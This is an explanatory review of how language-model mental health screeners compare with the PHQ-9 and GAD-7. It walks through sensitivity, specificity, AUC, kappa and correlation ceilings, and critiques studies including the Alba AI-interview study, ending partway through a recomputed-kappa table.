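# Language-model mental health screeners compared with validated clinical scales: how reliable they are and why they can appear to do better

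## Screening questionnaires, language-model screeners and measures of accuracy

A language-model mental health screener uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words) to turn a person's typed answers, social media posts or interview transcripts into a symptom score or a likely diagnosis. Rating scales, an older tool for the same job, are fixed questionnaires whose answers add up to a score. Two of the most widely used are the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, and researchers often compare new language-model screeners with one or both. To judge these comparisons, a reader needs to know what the scales measure, how accurate they are, and what "accurate" means when there is no definitive answer to check against.

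### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has nine items, one for each symptom of major depression in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. Respondents report how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27. By convention, 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe. The standard cut-off is 10, which means the test flags anyone who scores 10 or more.

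Very different answers can produce the same total. Someone who has eight symptoms on several days and one symptom on more than half the days scores 10. *Diagnostic utility of a one-item question to screen for depressive disorders* describes a stricter scoring rule, which requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. The same person would not meet this rule, because only one of their symptoms is that frequent.

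The Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) works in the same way but has seven items, so its total runs from 0 to 21. Its recommended cut-off is also 10. UCL's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder (GAD)-7 Scale* gives the first item as "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge", again over the last two weeks. Its developers designed the GAD-7 to detect generalised anxiety disorder, but clinicians now use it to screen for any anxiety disorder.

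Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 gives a diagnosis. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes screening as giving a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people not yet identified as possibly depressed, then assessing those who score above it. The diagnosis is made in that assessment, which needs information the score doesn't contain. Generalised anxiety disorder requires excessive worry on most days for six months, while the GAD-7 covers two weeks. A depressive episode can be part of major depressive disorder or bipolar disorder, and a PHQ-9 total cannot distinguish between them.

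Experts also disagree about whether screening helps patients. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it for depression, but the Canadian task force and the UK National Screening Committee do not. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomised people to screening or no screening with the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version. It showed no benefit, but fewer than 40 people in each intervention group screened positive, which is too few to settle the question. The US task force recommended screening for anxiety in 2023, and critics replied that routine screening would produce many false alarms and some needless medication. A more accurate screener would therefore not by itself show that screening helps patients.

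### Measures of accuracy on one table

Suppose 200 people fill in the PHQ-9 and then sit a structured diagnostic interview, in which an interviewer works through prescribed questions to check the diagnostic criteria one by one. Two common examples are the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM) and the MINI (Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview). The interview serves as the reference standard, the judgement that the researchers treat as the truth. Invented but realistic results might look like this:

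| | Depression on interview | No depression on interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more (flagged) | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 (cleared) | 6 | 136 | 142 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If a test flags 34 of 40 people with the disorder and clears 136 of 160 people without it, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test flags more people in both groups.

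A clinician looking at a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to have the disorder. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disorder, which here is 34 of 58, or 0.59. Although the test classifies 85% of each group correctly, about four in ten of the people it flags do not have the disorder, because the healthy group is four times as large and produces many false alarms. The positive predictive value is lower when the disorder is rarer.

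The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a test scores a random person with the disorder above a random person without it, counting ties as half. Pairing each of the 40 people with depression in the table with each of the 160 without it gives 6,400 pairs. In 34 × 136 = 4,624 of them, the test flags the depressed person and clears the other. In 6 × 24 = 144, it does the reverse. The remaining 1,632 pairs are ties, with both people flagged or both cleared, so they count as 816. The AUC is therefore (4,624 + 816) / 6,400 = 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

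That calculation uses only two grades of result. Researchers normally compute the AUC from the full range of scores, which breaks many of the ties (a 19 ranks above an 11) and usually gives a higher figure. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a single cut-off, it is popular for comparing tests that use different scales. It is less useful to a clinic, which has to choose a cut-off. Labels for AUC values mean little because they vary between schemes. An AUC of 0.86 is "moderate" in the scheme that *Predictive Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire‐9 for Depression in Poststroke Patients* uses and "good" in the one that a Cochrane review of the GAD-7 uses.

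Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two classifications beyond what chance would give. The PHQ-9 and the interview agree on 34 + 136 = 170 of the 200 people, or 85%. But a test that cleared everybody would agree with the interview on 160 people, or 80%, without detecting a single case. Kappa corrects for this. The PHQ-9 flags 29% of the group and the interview diagnoses 20%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other they would still agree on (0.29 × 0.20) + (0.71 × 0.80) = 62.6% of people. Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

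(0.85 − 0.626) / (1 − 0.626) = 0.60

A test that finds that nobody has the condition has a kappa of 0. Researchers also use kappa to measure how well two clinicians agree, without assuming that either is correct.

Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value, AUC and kappa all come from counting people in columns, and the reference standard determines who goes in which column. If the reference standard is the PHQ-9's own cut-off, the PHQ-9 scores exactly 1 on all five, whatever conditions the 200 people actually have. Researchers wouldn't test the PHQ-9 this way, but many studies treat a PHQ-9 score as the truth when they test a language model. In other datasets, the diagnosis attached to each person (the diagnosis label) comes from a medical record or from the person's own report. An interview is a better standard than any of these, though interviewers also make mistakes.

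### How accurate the two scales are

For the PHQ-9, Negeri and colleagues gathered the individual records of 44,503 participants in 100 studies, about 10% of whom had major depression, which let them calculate accuracy at every cut-off from 5 to 15. They left out people recruited from psychiatric settings or because of known depressive symptoms, since screening is meant to find unrecognised cases. For the GAD-7, the main source is the Cochrane review by Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (2025), which covers 48 studies and 19,228 people in 27 countries. The table gives the pooled results at a cut-off of 10 (or the nearest available for the GAD-7), with 95% confidence intervals.

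| Scale and disorder | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, major depression | Semi-structured interview | 0.85 (0.79–0.89) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.90 |
| PHQ-9, major depression | MINI | 0.74 (0.67–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.91) | 0.88 |
| PHQ-9, major depression | Other fully structured interview | 0.64 (0.53–0.74) | 0.88 (0.83–0.92) | 0.84 |
| GAD-7, generalised anxiety disorder | All interview types | 0.64 (0.56–0.72) | 0.91 (0.87–0.93) | 0.86 |
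| GAD-7, any anxiety disorder | All interview types | 0.48 (0.40–0.57) | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.80 |

The PHQ-9 rows differ only in the kind of interview, and sensitivity varies by 21 points. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) explain the difference between interviews in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*. A semi-structured interview such as the SCID is "akin to a guided diagnostic conversation". The interviewer, normally a trained clinician, starts from standard questions but may add others and uses judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, a lay person reads a script word for word, which may make the result more repeatable but less valid. The MINI is a short, fully structured interview whose designers meant it to err on the side of including people.

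Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to extra diagnoses made by scripted interviews and the MINI. Earlier studies, which allowed for differences between participants, found that both produce a substantial number of false positives compared with semi-structured interviews. Many of the people with these extra diagnoses presumably have low PHQ-9 scores, so the PHQ-9 appears to miss them. The three groups of studies involved different people, so the type of interview may not explain the whole difference, but no available explanation is better.

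A language-model screener with a sensitivity of 0.75 looks clearly worse than the PHQ-9 if the PHQ-9's sensitivity is taken to be 0.85, and clearly better if it is taken to be 0.64. If a study tests a screener against one kind of interview but takes the PHQ-9's sensitivity from studies that used another, the comparison reflects differences between the interviews as much as differences between the tests.

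The PHQ-9 is also slightly more accurate among the people screening is meant for. Among participants confirmed to have no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, its specificity against semi-structured interviews rose from 0.85 to 0.89, while its sensitivity was unchanged. Even so, Negeri and colleagues calculate that its positive predictive value would be only 23% where 5% of people have major depression, and 65% where 25% do.

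The GAD-7 is the weaker of the two at its usual cut-off. Aktürk and colleagues give an example of 1,000 people, 120 of whom have generalised anxiety disorder. The GAD-7 flags 156 people, 77 of them correctly, and misses 43, a sensitivity of about 0.64. It also misses about half of people with any anxiety disorder. An earlier review for the US task force had put sensitivity for generalised anxiety disorder higher, at 0.79, based on a handful of studies.

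Aktürk and colleagues reasonably call their estimates "rough averages", since results varied widely between single studies. Sensitivity for generalised anxiety disorder ranged from 0.09 in a primary care sample to 0.91 in an epilepsy clinic. They found no significant difference between interview types for the GAD-7, but with results this scattered they could easily have missed a real one. They rated only eight of the 48 studies as having a low risk of bias. Researchers often chose the cut-off after seeing the data, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it will be with new patients.

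The GAD-7's low sensitivity is partly due to the cut-off of 10. In one of the review's models, a cut-off of 7 gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78. A language-model screener that "catches more cases than the GAD-7" may therefore do no better than the GAD-7 with a lower cut-off, and the claim means little without the screener's specificity.

### Three designs of language-model screener

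The argument for using free text is that a rating scale loses information. Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023), in *Beyond rating scales*, asked 100 people how they were feeling, first with an open text box and then with a 20-item scale of emotions. By a standard measure of the diversity of responses, the free text carried 4.8 times as much information. They concede that this does not make free text a better measurement, since the extra information may be unrelated to the condition of interest. Developers of screeners have tried three ways to extract the relevant information.

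**Vectors and a trained statistical model.** Here the language model only converts text into numbers, and an ordinary statistical model does the scoring.

1. Participants answer an open question, and the researchers attach a label to each answer, such as the person's PHQ-9 total or diagnosis.
2. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, converts each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "great" in "I feel great" and "great" in "my life is a great mess" get different vectors.
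3. The researchers combine the word vectors into one vector per person, often by averaging, and compress it further if the sample is small.
4. They fit a regression, which finds the weights that best turn those numbers into the labels, and test it on people whom they kept out of the fitting.

Kjell and colleagues report that compression makes the method workable with as few as 50 participants, and that about 500 can bring its accuracy close to that achieved with much larger samples. The method's main strength is that researchers can download the model and freeze it, so the same text always gets the same score. Kjell and colleagues considered the models behind ChatGPT unsuitable for most assessment research because OpenAI kept them closed and often changed them. The method's weakness is in step 1, because a regression fitted to PHQ-9 totals is trained to predict those totals, including any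 errors in them.

One design prompts a general model to rate a text, which needs no training data. The researcher gives a model such as GPT-4o the text and written instructions, for example to mark whether each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms is present, or to score each from 0 to 3. A program then adds up the answers and applies a cut-off. Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health*, distinguish bare instructions, instructions with a few worked examples, and instructions that also lay out the reasoning steps. They warn that the output is highly sensitive to the wording. They also tried fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on examples of the task, but found that it was difficult and did worse than prompting.

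Roy and colleagues applied the method to social media posts, where GPT-4o-mini identified PHQ-9 symptoms with an accuracy of 0.94. That number is hard to interpret because of how they built the reference standard. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, marked the symptoms first, and the researchers kept only the markings that clinicians agreed with. This removed passages that GPT-4o had misread, which GPT-4o-mini may well misread too. The clinicians agreed well among themselves, with a kappa of 0.74, but their agreement is not evidence about the missing posts. Nobody interviewed the people who wrote the posts, so the study did not compare the model's results with diagnoses. Any rating of existing text is also limited by what the text mentions. If a post never mentions sleep, the model has to guess about sleep or score it as no problem.

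**A model that conducts the interview.** A screener can get around that limit by questioning the person and then producing a score or a verdict from the replies. In less structured versions, the model also chooses the follow-up questions, so it can fail to ask something important as well as misread the answers.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a tightly controlled screener on ChatGPT-4o for *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*. It follows a fixed sequence of ten prompts based on a seven-item depression scale, the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen. On self-blame, for instance, the model asks whether people are more self-critical than before, blame themselves for their shortcomings, and worry that bad events are their fault. It replies politely and does not comment on the answers. It then scores each item by matching the overall meaning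 of the replies to the scale's own descriptions, which for self-blame range from 0 (none) to 3 (blaming oneself for anything bad that happens), and adds up the seven scores.

The researchers tested the system on 115 people at a university-affiliated psychological centre in Zhengzhou, China, with a psychiatrist's diagnosis as the reference standard. At a cut-off of 3, the system flagged 25 of the 28 people with depression and 10 of the 87 without it, for a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.89, a positive predictive value of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.72. The AUC was 0.95. (The paper gives the PHQ-9's raw agreement with the psychiatrists as 71.4%, but that is its sensitivity; the other figures imply agreement of about 83%.) For safety reasons, the researchers did not invite 12 people with severe depression, so the result covers only milder cases. They also chose the cut-off of 3 because it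 worked best in the same 115 people. At the original scale's published cut-off of 4, the system's sensitivity was 0.79 and its specificity 0.98.

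## Studies that check models against questionnaire scores

Most people finish a PHQ-9 in under a minute, while a psychiatrist's diagnosis takes an appointment, so many researchers test a screener by checking how closely its scores follow a rating scale's. They usually measure this with the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. These studies give good evidence that people's own words contain much of the information that a questionnaire collects. For mostly arithmetic reasons, they can't show that a model does better than the questionnaire.

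### From word lists to free text

Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, asked people whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks and whether they had been worried. Everyone answered each question in four formats: picking five words from a list of 31, writing five words of their own, writing five short phrases, and writing at least a paragraph. They then filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and two longer scales, the CES-D for depression and the Penn State Worry Questionnaire.

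The scoring used vectors from RoBERTa-large, an open model, and a regression on the scale totals. The researchers fitted their models on data from 963 people recruited online in 2020, about half of them because they reported a current diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder. They then pre-registered the finished models, putting them on public record before collecting the test data so that nobody could adjust a model after seeing how it did. In January 2024 they tested the models on 145 new people, 122 of whom answered everything again two weeks later.

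| Answer format | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Two-week retest, PHQ-9 model | Correlation with GAD-7 | Two-week retest, GAD-7 model | Median time for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a list | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 55 s |
| Own words | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 120 s |
| Phrases | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 133 s |
| Free text | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 180 s |
| The scale itself | – | 0.85 | – | 0.86 | 66 s |

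Across all four scales, the correlations in the new sample ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. Every model passed the 0.50 threshold that the researchers had set in advance, and on average the models did slightly better than in the original sample. This is a strong result for models that were more than three years old and had not been trained on data from these people. The scores are still rough for an individual, though. PHQ-9 totals in the new sample had a standard deviation of 7.1, so a correlation of 0.66 leaves a typical error of 7.1 × √(1 − 0.66²) = 5.3 points, about the width of one PHQ-9 severity band.

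Answers picked from the word list tracked the scales at least as well as answers in any other format, even though they carried the least information by the measure that Kjell and colleagues used to argue for free text (24, against 437 for paragraphs about depression and 61 for the PHQ-9). Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because the list consisted of the words that earlier participants had used most often to describe depression or worry. The list therefore already excluded most of what was irrelevant to the scales.

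Retest reliability was clearly worse for the models than for the scales. Because the models were frozen, all of the change in their scores came from people writing something different the second time. Gu and colleagues suggest that language may reflect real changes over two weeks that the scales are not sensitive enough to detect, but the study had no independent measure of who had changed. It is at least as likely that people with steady symptoms mention different things on different days.

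Combining all eight answers raised the correlation in the original sample to 0.78 for the PHQ-9 and 0.77 for the GAD-7. But the combined model's predictions of the two scales correlated with each other at 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the scales themselves. The model therefore separated depression from anxiety less clearly than the scales did, and its extra accuracy probably came partly from measuring general distress. Participants also always described their state in words before they filled in the scales, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced their ratings and raised the correlations.

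### Diaries and unfinished sentences

Participants in Gu and colleagues' study answered a direct question about depression or worry. Agreement with self-report tends to be lower when the text is about something else.

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults record a one-minute diary each day about the day's most significant event, for about 15 entries each. Six models, none of them trained on these participants' data, rated every transcript from 0 to 100 on five broad kinds of problem, such as negative emotion and disinhibition. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers averaged the six models' ratings and compared them with participants' answers to a daily 81-item questionnaire.

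The average correlation was 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for one person's day-to-day changes. The correlation was highest for negative emotion, at 0.61 between people. Split-half reliability, which measures whether two halves of the data give similar results, averaged 0.70. An average of 0.42 is impressive for a minute of talk a day on no particular topic. Ringwald and colleagues point out that it is about as high as the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by friends, family or clinicians.

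The ratings also correlated with clinical interviews held at the start of the study, at 0.54 for negative emotion. For antagonism and rigid self-control, the correlations were below 0.15, but the daily questionnaire's were no higher. The study used neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7, so it can't show how a diary would compare with them.

In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) used existing text from a hospital in Seoul, where 1,064 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 had completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families, gender and other people. They tested how well language models could use this text to identify patients who had scored at least "moderate" on one of two self-report depression scales. The best system combined vectors from an OpenAI model with a trained classifier and used only the sentences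 about the self. It had an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Three chat models, including GPT-4o, had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 on the same sentences.

The difference between those figures is partly an artefact, because the chat models answered only yes or no, which usually lowers the AUC. The best system had an accuracy of 0.82, but calling every patient depressed would have been right 76% of the time, since 810 of the 1,064 patients were above the cut-off. Lho and colleagues warn that the system may be detecting general distress, because the target was a self-report score and the sample included only psychiatric patients.

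### The ceiling on a correlation

Claims that language models have nearly caught up with rating scales go back to a study of well-being that Kjell and colleagues cite in their review. The study used answers from 608 people to predict their scores on a scale of harmony in life. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.85, compared with about 0.72 for earlier methods that ignored word order. Kjell and colleagues describe 0.85 as close to the theoretical upper limit, meaning the scale's own reliability.

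There is a limit, but it isn't quite that one. Test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between people, and researchers often estimate it by testing people twice. Write X for the PHQ-9 total and Y for the model's score:

X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y

Suppose that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. They then widen the spread of X and of Y without making the two move together any more than the true scores do. The standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores, so

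correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T_X, T_Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Because the correlation between the true scores can't exceed 1, the highest correlation anyone should expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Based on the two-week retest figures, random error would limit the correlation between the free-text model and the PHQ-9 to about √(0.85 × 0.66) = 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 0.75 gives 0.88, an estimate of how well the two would correlate if neither contained random error. Free text and the PHQ-9 therefore appear to measure mostly the same thing.

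A model's correlation with a questionnaire can exceed the questionnaire's own reliability. If the PHQ-9 has a reliability of 0.85, a second measure with no error could correlate with it at up to √0.85 = 0.92. Gu and colleagues used a lower ceiling of 0.79, the average of the PHQ-9's retest reliability and its internal consistency, and their combined model came close to it at 0.78. The combined model's own retest reliability was 0.76, which gives a ceiling of √(0.85 × 0.76) = 0.80. The model was therefore near its limit, but much of that limit came from its own unreliability, and a more reliable model would have had a higher ceiling.

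The calculated ceiling is a guide, and a model's result can exceed it. For the GAD-7, the word-list model reached 0.75 against a ceiling of √(0.86 × 0.60) = 0.72. Chance could explain this in a sample this small, and so could the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated, but people answered both in one sitting, so a bad morning would have pushed both scores the same way. Retesting also counts real change over two weeks as error, which makes both measures look less reliable than they are and so lowers the ceiling.

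### Why the PHQ-9 cannot lose on PHQ-9 scores

Even a model with the best possible score would only have matched the PHQ-9, because the researchers count any difference from the PHQ-9 total as the model's error.

Some of a screener's departures from the questionnaire score could be improvements. For example, a new parent might score 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite, 2 for concentration and 0 for everything else, for a total of 10, which is high enough to be flagged. In the text box, the parent writes that the past two weeks have been exhausting and very happy. A screener that interprets this sensibly might give a score of 2, and the researchers would record an error of eight points. A screener that had simply learned to give exhausted people high scores would look more accurate.

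The same thing can happen across a whole sample. Suppose that the PHQ-9 correlates at 0.80 with how depressed people really are. Compare two imaginary screeners:

| Screener | Correlation with the PHQ-9 | Correlation with true severity |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect measure of depression | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A copy of the PHQ-9 with some random error added | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |

The copy ranks first by a wide margin when judged against the PHQ-9. This ranking is wrong even when the researchers know all the correlations exactly, so more data would not correct it.

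A model trained on PHQ-9 totals could still, in principle, come closer to the truth than a single PHQ-9 total. If someone ticks the wrong box by accident, nothing in their text will reflect it, and a regression fitted to hundreds of people tends to average out such mistakes. The model does learn errors that leave a trace in the text, like the new parent's exhaustion. Even if the model were more accurate than the questionnaire, comparing it with PHQ-9 totals could not show that.

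The results for Jin and colleagues' interactive screener depended heavily on the standard used. Its scores correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.45, and the two tests' classifications agreed with a kappa of 0.43, which would be mediocre if the PHQ-9 were the standard. Against psychiatrists' diagnoses, the screener had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the PHQ-9. However, people diagnosed with depression in this sample had unusually low PHQ-9 scores. Their median was 6, well below the usual cut-off, perhaps because the sample had no severe cases.

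### Outcomes outside the scale

Proponents of language-based assessment accept most of this. Kjell and colleagues call rating scales a proxy for a person's true state and argue that researchers should validate both methods against something else, such as behaviour or the judgement of experts who have several kinds of evidence. If a model's scores predict a relevant outcome better than the scale's do, they contain information that the scale's scores lack. This argument is sound, but the results so far are weak.

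Gu and colleagues tested this with three outcomes that their 145 new participants reported: sick leave for mental health reasons over three months and over a year, and healthcare visits for mental health over a year. They report that the free-text models matched or beat the scales in 9 of 12 comparisons. The table gives the correlations for the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7.

| Outcome | PHQ-9 | PHQ-9 model, depression text | GAD-7 | GAD-7 model, worry text | GAD-7 model, depression text |
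|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave, 3 months | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Sick leave, 1 year | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Healthcare visits, 1 year | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The PHQ-9 equals or beats the free-text model trained to predict it on all three outcomes. Across all the scales, the models match or beat the scale in nine of twelve comparisons. Six of those nine involve the two anxiety scales, and the models counted there were given people's answers to the question about depression. In this sample, depression was more closely tied to sick leave and healthcare visits than anxiety was, so a model given text about depression has an advantage over the GAD-7 whichever scale it was trained to predict. When the anxiety models are given the answers about worry instead, they match or beat their scales in only two of six comparisons, which lowers the total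 from nine to five.

These differences are all too small to mean much. With 145 people, a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.39. More than half of the participants reported no sick leave and no visits, so the results depend heavily on a handful of people.

Predicting later symptoms is a more demanding test. Stallman and Haeffel (2025), in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, used data from 930 American undergraduates who had completed the Cognitive Style Questionnaire. It asks people to imagine 12 misfortunes, such as failing to get on with a partner or doing badly in an exam, and write down what would have caused each one. They then rate whether that cause would last, whether it would affect other parts of their lives and what it would imply about them. These ratings make up the score.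 The researchers gave the written causes to GPT models, mostly GPT-4, and asked for a risk score. They then compared how well the two scores predicted depressive symptoms between four weeks and six months later, after adjusting for symptoms at the start.

The questionnaire's score did predict later symptoms. The researchers tried 30 prompts on GPT, seven of which supplied questionnaire scores instead of text. Four prompts gave a statistically significant result the first time, and two of those were significant again when the researchers reran them. With 30 attempts at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would reach significance by chance. For one prompt that failed on the second run, the scores from the two runs correlated at only 0.44, although the texts and instructions were identical.

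Both of the remaining prompts used numerical scores. One used a GPT-3.5 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the depression scores of 75 students, who were also among the 930 it was tested on. The other included sample answers with risk scores attached. Each prompt added 1% or less to the variation that the questionnaire and starting symptoms explained. In an independent sample, the questionnaire predicted later symptoms but neither prompt did.

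Stallman and Haeffel give a convincing reason for the failure. Two students blamed their imagined misfortunes on nearly the same things, mostly not working hard enough and not being outgoing enough. On the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 7, one scored 5.04 and the other 2.46, because the first thought of these causes as lasting and far-reaching and the second did not. Nothing in the written answers showed this difference, so a better model wouldn't have found it either.

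The study is weaker evidence against language-model screeners than its title suggests. The students wrote short explanations of imaginary events, which is very different from describing how they had felt over the previous two weeks. Judging by its test statistic, the questionnaire itself explained only about 0.6% of the variation in later symptoms beyond what the starting symptoms explained. The failure in the second sample is also uncertain, because the fine-tuned model's confidence interval there, −1.31 to 4.59, includes the original estimate of 2.18.

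An earlier study had a better result for text. Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024), in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, rewrote the nine PHQ-9 items as neutral open questions, such as how people had been sleeping lately. In two studies with 467 people in total, ChatGPT rated how positive and how negative each answer was. People whose answers were more negative tended to have higher PHQ-9 scores three weeks later than their starting scores would have predicted. The finding held in both studies and when human raters replaced ChatGPT, but not when the researchers used a program that counts emotional words.

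The effect was small. The starting PHQ-9 score correlated with the later one at 0.78 in the first study and 0.84 in the second, so it accounted for roughly 61% and 71% of the variation in later scores. By a rough calculation from the reported effect sizes, ChatGPT's ratings added about 1.4 percentage points in the first study and half a point in the second. Hur and colleagues present the method as a complement to questionnaires, and these results don't justify a much stronger claim.

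Measurement error in the first PHQ-9 is also a simpler explanation than the text predicting real change. Someone whose depression stays at a true score of 10 might score 8 on the first PHQ-9 and 10 on the second. If their writing sounds like that of a person who scores 10, the text will seem to have predicted a two-point rise in depression that didn't happen. Any second measure of current depression would do the same, because two imperfect measurements are better than one. The outcome was also a PHQ-9 score, so the study couldn't have shown that the text picked up something the scale misses. Giving the PHQ-9 twice at the start and averaging the scores would remove part of the measurement error and show whether the text still added anything.

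## Head-to-head comparisons using self-reported diagnoses

Researchers can only show that a screener is more accurate than a rating scale by judging both against a third measure. A diagnosis is the obvious choice, and the cheapest way to get one is to ask people which diagnoses a clinician has given them. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison and is the main source of the claim that AI interviews are more accurate than rating scales. Its interview may well be better than some of the scales for some disorders, but the published figures contradict one another too badly to show how much better.

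### The design of the Alba study

The participants came from an earlier, unpublished study, which had recruited 550 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. There were 50 people for each of nine disorders and 100 healthy controls. People in the disorder groups had to confirm that a clinician had diagnosed them and that the diagnosis was ongoing, but the researchers did not verify their answers.

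Sikström and colleagues contacted these people again, and 303 took part, 248 with a disorder and 55 as controls. Most of the 248 had several disorders, and together they reported 705 diagnoses, nearly three each. These included 193 of depression, 186 of generalised anxiety disorder and 98 of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The other six disorders had between 31 and 57 cases each.

Participants typed or spoke to Alba, an AI assistant on a commercial platform that clinics in Sweden and elsewhere use. Alba ran on a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, which was given written instructions but no extra training. The interview had three phases.

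1. In the hypothesis phase, the model asked open questions about the person's mental health and settled on a preliminary diagnosis.
2. In the validation phase, it went through the DSM-5 criteria for that diagnosis one at a time, with follow-up questions where an answer was unclear.
3. In the assessment phase, which participants did not see, it estimated how likely the person was to meet the criteria for each of the nine disorders. The researchers counted 50% or more as a positive result.

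The researchers reused participants' rating-scale scores from the earlier study, so the scales and the interview describe different periods, and the article doesn't give the interval between them. Each scale had a cut-off from the literature, such as 10 for the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. Nobody tuned the thresholds for the scales or the interview to this sample, which is an improvement on Jin and colleagues' study. But for substance use, the only cut-off listed is for the DUDIT, a scale of drug problems, so someone with an alcohol disorder who takes no drugs would count as a case the scale missed.

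About 72% of participants called the interview very or extremely relevant and 57% called it very or extremely empathic, although they had volunteered to come back and talk to an AI.

### Conflicting accounts of the result

In the published abstract, Sikström and colleagues report that the interview agreed more closely with diagnoses than the scales did and had higher sensitivity and specificity. They mention no exceptions. In the conference abstract *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Interviewing of Mental Health*, which covers an interview study of the same size, Sikstrom (2025) describes the results as "non-significantly different" from those of the scales.

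The article gives two conflicting accounts of which differences were significant. According to the results text, the only significant difference was for eating disorders, and it was no longer significant after correction for nine comparisons. The accompanying table gives a p-value of 0.16 for eating disorders, which is not significant even before correction. It shows significant differences for depression (p = 0.04), bipolar disorder (0.002), and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and autism (both printed as 0.0000). The last three would remain significant after the correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056. The discussion section matches the table, listing all four disorders as ones where the model did better.

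Lund University's press release, *AI-assisted interviews increase accuracy in diagnosing mental illness*, reports higher accuracy "in eight of the nine diagnoses". In the table, the model's kappa is higher for six disorders, equal for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and substance use, and lower for anxiety. The count of eight is possible only if the model's kappa was slightly higher for the two tied disorders before rounding. The release also refers to "confirmed" and "actual" diagnoses, although the participants had reported them themselves.

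According to the same release, Sverker Sikström, who led the research, founded the company behind Alba. His financial interest makes an independent replication more valuable, but the problems with the numbers would be just as serious if he had no stake in the company.

### Recomputing kappa

The article gives the sensitivity, specificity and number of cases for each disorder, which is enough to calculate kappa and compare it with the printed value. The table lists the model's figure first and the scale's second.

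| Disorder (scale and cut-off) | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Printed kappa | Recomputed kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, 10) | 193 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| Generalised anxiety (GAD-7, 10) | 186 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.02 / 0.13 |
| PTSD (NSESSS-PTSD, 14) | 98 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.25 |
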